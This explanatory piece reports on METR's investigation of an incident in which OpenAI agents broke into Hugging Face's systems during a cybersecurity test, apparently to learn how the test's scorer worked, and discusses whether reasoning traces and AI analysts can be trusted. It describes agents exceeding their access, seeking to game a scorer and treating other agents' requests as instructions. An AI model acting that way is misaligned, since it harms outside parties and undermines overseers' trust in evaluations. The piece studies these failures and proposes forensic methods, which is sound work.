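In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and judged that the agents seemed to be motivated primarily by a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

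The judgement is based mostly on what the agents wrote. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Many agents wrote that their task couldn't be completed in the intended way, which makes it less likely that they were mainly looking for legitimate solutions.

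Unlike game agents, language models can write out their reasoning, but it is uncertain how far that reasoning can be trusted. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. This makes the reasoning somewhat better evidence, because the models have had less incentive to write what an assessor would like to read. But a stated reason may have little influence on what an agent does. METR found that agents sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed their conduct.

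The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it, though they say such AI analysts are often unreliable. This model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out.

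Even if METR's judgement is correct, it identifies only a means, since an agent would study a scorer in order to get a passing score. The agent might want that score for its own sake, or because it believed it had been instructed to pass. Some of the conduct may have had other causes. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from one another as instructions. Many also wrote about helping other agents when it did nothing for their own task, which a desire for a high score doesn't explain.

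*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general point that a harmful action isn't enough to show that a model has harmful aims, because the model may have had benign reasons. The essay proposes follow-up experiments, which it calls *model forensics*. For instance, a developer could block the behaviour with a simple text filter and see whether the model finds a way round it, as one would expect if it were deliberately subverting the developer's wishes. The test with the coin behind a window uses the same idea.

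In this case, nobody could run such experiments on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain the models with parts of that data removed. With that access, investigators could give an agent a task whose score is already fixed, or one with no other agents to help, and see whether it still tries to find out how the scorer works.
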